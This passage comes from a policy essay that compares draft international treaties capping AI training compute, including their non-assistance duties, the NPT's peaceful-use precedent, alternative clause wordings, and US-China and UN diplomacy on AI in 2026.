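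The paper also answers the objection that its plan would enable authoritarian government. It accepts that governments could misuse powers to track researchers and inspect training, but argues that a race to superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the technology. This reply will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely and near. Others will see the draft as imposing surveillance now to guard against a danger that may never arise.

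### A draft that bans only the systems

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a shorter text that does not ban AI research. Parties would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10^24 operations, and regulate those between 10^21 and 10^24. They would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computation these used.

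The draft does not ban assisting, encouraging or inducing, and it defines "algorithmic improvement" without restricting it. Instead, the parties would meet at least once a year to review the main limit, because better methods let developers reach dangerous abilities with less computation. The university team could therefore publish its paper, and the parties would respond by lowering the limit. This would affect every developer near the limit, including those who never used the method.

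Renting out chips on a state's territory for a prohibited run would still be a problem for that state, because the system would be developed there. A state that sent its best engineers to rescue a prohibited run in a country outside the treaty would probably not breach the draft. The engineers would not be transferring a finished system, and the general rule on aiding another state's wrongful act would not apply, since that country would have broken no promise.

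The two drafts set the same limit of 10^24 operations but count them differently. Miotti's draft counts operations on 32-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues' draft counts either the equivalent in 16-bit operations or the total number of operations, whichever is higher. Modern training often uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A run of 1.5 × 10^24 operations on 16-bit numbers would clearly exceed the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, but its developer could argue that it counted as only about 0.75 × 10^24 under Miotti's.

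Critics of compute thresholds would object to both drafts. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so governments that rely on a fixed number are likely to miss dangerous systems. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who are more favourable, argued the same year that computation is a good first filter for deciding which models need scrutiny, but that governments should not use it alone to decide what precautions a model needs. A treaty that bans every training run above a fixed number would use it alone in this way. Scher and colleagues reply that they would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

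MIRI's informal *Summary* of its agreement, published in May 2026, keeps the same limits and the same ban on assisting, encouraging or sharing prohibited research. It also requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, during which the other parties may try to ensure that the departing state does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. They could remove its chips, but its researchers would keep what they had learned from the other parties while it was a member.

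### The right to peaceful use

*The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) explains the conditions in Article IV of the NPT. The article's first paragraph preserves the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II", so it does not protect a weapons programme. The second promises "the fullest possible exchange" and gives every party the right to take part in it.

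Governments have disputed these words since the negotiations. Developing countries often argue that export controls infringe the right, particularly controls on enrichment and reprocessing, which can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. Iran has said the same of sanctions and of the attacks on its nuclear facilities. In 2005 Ford answered for the United States that "fullest possible" allows for limits and that no party has to supply any particular technology to another. He added that suppliers should withhold help if they *believe* it would facilitate proliferation, which is a lower standard than knowledge.

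Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department for 30 years, largely agrees with the American position. Several countries proposed amendments spelling out rights to fuel-cycle technology and duties to supply fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt them. The American interpretation fits the text, because a state can facilitate exchange in general while refusing a particular sale. But both men have represented the world's most influential supplier, and a right that each supplier can limit as it sees fit is of little use to a country that every supplier refuses.

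Article IV of the NPT had practical effects. The International Atomic Energy Agency spent $2.5 million on technical assistance in 1968 and $156 million in 2024. Goodman calculates that this is about 50 per cent more than inflation, population growth and the agency's growing membership can explain. Donors gave extra money to projects in NPT countries to show that joining brought benefits.

The Biological Weapons Convention contains a similar promise of the fullest possible exchange for peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by barring its parties from keeping trade restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the convention and hinder peaceful chemistry. Iran and other developing countries have cited this rule against the Australia Group, a group of mostly Western states that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological items. The group's members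 answer that their controls serve the convention by keeping materials away from weapons programmes.

Neither AI draft gives its parties a comparable right to exchange knowledge. MIRI's draft permits and encourages applied research, and makes it easier for members than for outsiders to buy chips. Miotti's would have parties work in good faith to spread the benefits of safe AI worldwide. An AI version of Article IV could protect general education in machine learning, training below the limit, the use of existing models, and exchanges between scientists on these subjects. If it kept the words "without discrimination", governments would also find it harder to exclude students by nationality.

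Such a right would not override the non-assistance duty, because it would apply only "in conformity with" that duty. A government that knowingly rented chips for a prohibited run could not cite peaceful cooperation as a defense. The right would matter most when the duty was unclear. A court or another government would find it harder to argue that teaching or publishing was a breach merely because someone might misuse the knowledge.

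A right to the *benefits* of AI would revive the dispute over nuclear fuel. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed reliable supplies of reactor fuel for countries that gave up enrichment and reprocessing, and some countries suspected an attempt to take away their rights. A country asked to give up training large models in return for access to American or Chinese ones might be similarly suspicious, especially if the supplier could cut off access during a quarrel.

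### Verbs, lists and knowledge

Drafters could reuse the NPT's undefined verbs. Broad words cover methods of helping not yet invented, and governments know them from other treaties. But each government may declare its own interpretation, as happened with the landmine treaty. Companies and researchers would also have to guess what the duty meant for them until their parliaments passed laws.

A list of covered conduct, like the one in MIRI's Article VIII, would settle whether teaching or chip rental can ever count as assistance. An open list, introduced by "including", would also make it harder to escape the duty by renaming an activity. But a list does not specify how much a teacher must know to breach the duty, and the word "teaching", left unqualified, could alarm computer science departments.

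An AI treaty could adopt the broad reading's knowledge standard by adding the word "knowingly", or the narrow reading's intention standard by adding "in order to support". Either phrase would make it unnecessary to argue about why the negotiators of the 2017 nuclear ban rejected Sweden's amendment. A knowledge rule suits compute rentals, because providers keep records and are often indifferent to their customers' aims. An intention rule is better for publishing, because a knowledge rule would make a scientist's freedom to publish depend on the quality of her government's intelligence.

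Treaty drafters could also make knowledge easier to prove. Under MIRI's Article XI, a party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. A treaty could add that if a party receives specific information about a transfer and does not investigate, it is presumed to know of the transfer from then on. The party should be able to rebut this presumption, because otherwise a rival could block lawful trade by sending accusations.

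### Numbers, exemptions, licences and rulings

A numerical limit can define the prohibited AI, as in both drafts, or cap the help itself, as in the American rule of November 2026. A cap suits help measured in chips and hours better than it suits advice, because an hour of advice may be worthless or may save a month of computing. Any such limit would need a stated number format and a quick way to lower it.

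An exemption for published research would protect universities and spare governments most disputes over censorship. It should also cover private discussion of dangerous flaws, or it would repeat the mistake made in export controls on intrusion software. It should not cover a paper that a government releases to help a particular project. An exemption for safety work is harder to write, because some safety advice also improves the training run. Drafters could limit it to protection against theft and to tests whose detailed results the developer does not receive.

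Officials would learn from licence applications what the recipient wanted, so the government could no longer claim ignorance. Requiring licences for every foreign student or paper would overwhelm the system. They make more sense for large rentals of computing power and for work on training runs above the treaty's limit, which few people have experience with. The treaty would have to state that a licence does not excuse the government, because otherwise a state could authorise its own breach.

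An agency could answer questions in advance. The research division in MIRI's proposed treaty would rule on requests from researchers, organisations and governments, so the university team could ask before publishing. But the division would include a representative of every party and receive all controlled research, so its reviews could spread the methods. The American and Chinese governments could each veto the technical body's decisions, and either might use its veto to protect its own companies. A small permanent staff sworn to secrecy would leak less than a committee of national representatives, and the agency could publish its general rules without publishing the methods it reviewed.

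The table compares these choices for one difficult case, in which a government body gives help in the ordinary course of its work, knowing that the help will contribute significantly to a prohibited run abroad. In the publishing column, the body has good intelligence that the developer will use the paper. In the training column, it keeps a doctoral student on large runs after learning that she must join the project. Each row changes the illustrative clause in one respect, and the entries show which reading would make the conduct a breach.

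| Wording | Publishing | Training | Consulting | Renting compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verbs | Broad only | Broad only | Both | Broad only |
| Open list naming all four activities | Broad only | Broad only | Both | Broad only |
| "Knowingly" | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| "In order to support" | Neither | Neither | Both | Neither |
| Cap on the amount of compute rented | Broad only | Broad only | Both | Both, above the cap |
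| Ban on sharing named methods | Both, if it names this one | Both, if she learns a named method | Both | Broad only |
| Exemption for published and safety research | Neither | Broad only | Both, except for safety advice | Broad only |
| Licence for each kind of help | Both, if unlicensed | Both, if unlicensed | Both, if unlicensed | Both, if unlicensed |
| Binding rulings by an agency | As the agency rules | As the agency rules | As the agency rules | As the agency rules |

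Consulting is a breach on both readings under nearly every wording, because an adviser who fixes a run wants it to succeed. The list doesn't change the result here because nobody doubts that consulting is assistance. It would matter more if a government denied that teaching could ever be assistance.

No single row treats all four activities sensibly, so a treaty could apply different mental elements to different kinds of help. For example:

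1. No Party shall knowingly assist, encourage or induce any other State or person to develop prohibited AI, including by supplying compute, advice on training, or experience of runs above the limit.
2. Each Party shall by law prohibit persons under its jurisdiction from giving such help.
3. General education, research published for all readers, and advice on preventing theft or testing for dangerous abilities shall breach this Article only if a Party intends them to support the development of prohibited AI.

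This text would cover a state-owned cloud company that kept renting chips to a training run it knew was prohibited, and the laboratory that kept the doctoral student on its large runs. It would not restrict undergraduate teaching or most papers. The drawback is that a government could publish an efficient training method while knowing that a prohibited project would use it. A short delay would limit the damage, and the parties could ban the release of a few named methods that proved exceptionally dangerous. The second paragraph adds a duty to regulate private companies, which the illustrative clause lacks.

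### Where governments stand

No government has agreed to anything like this. In September 2026 the United States and China announced talks on AI after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China presented the talks as a way of advancing AI (The Express Tribune 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

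Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims on the eve of another summit, in Shenzhen in November. Besides the warning channel, he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. The aims he described did not include a limit on training or a ban on helping other states.

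Some of these plans match the early steps that MIRI proposes on the way to its agreement. The two governments would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and start tracking chips domestically. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs. Binding limits on training and research would come later. The incident channel resembles one of those steps, but a warning after an incident gives less information than advance notice of a training run. If the two countries ever agreed to a ban, exchanges on testing would also raise the question of which safety advice counts as assistance.

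At the close of a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a similar proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to make access to their combined markets depend on safety tests and audits. They note that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed an international AI agency, and they look ahead to a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

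Campaigners want governments to move faster. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination but wrote that the urgency required practical solutions. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

The UN's talks on autonomous weapons show how slow it can be to negotiate a binding text. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations on rules for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. On 21 November 2026 the states meeting in Geneva agreed only to spend two more years developing a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.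 A treaty limiting frontier AI would cover a different subject, but it would also need the consent of at least one of those two countries.
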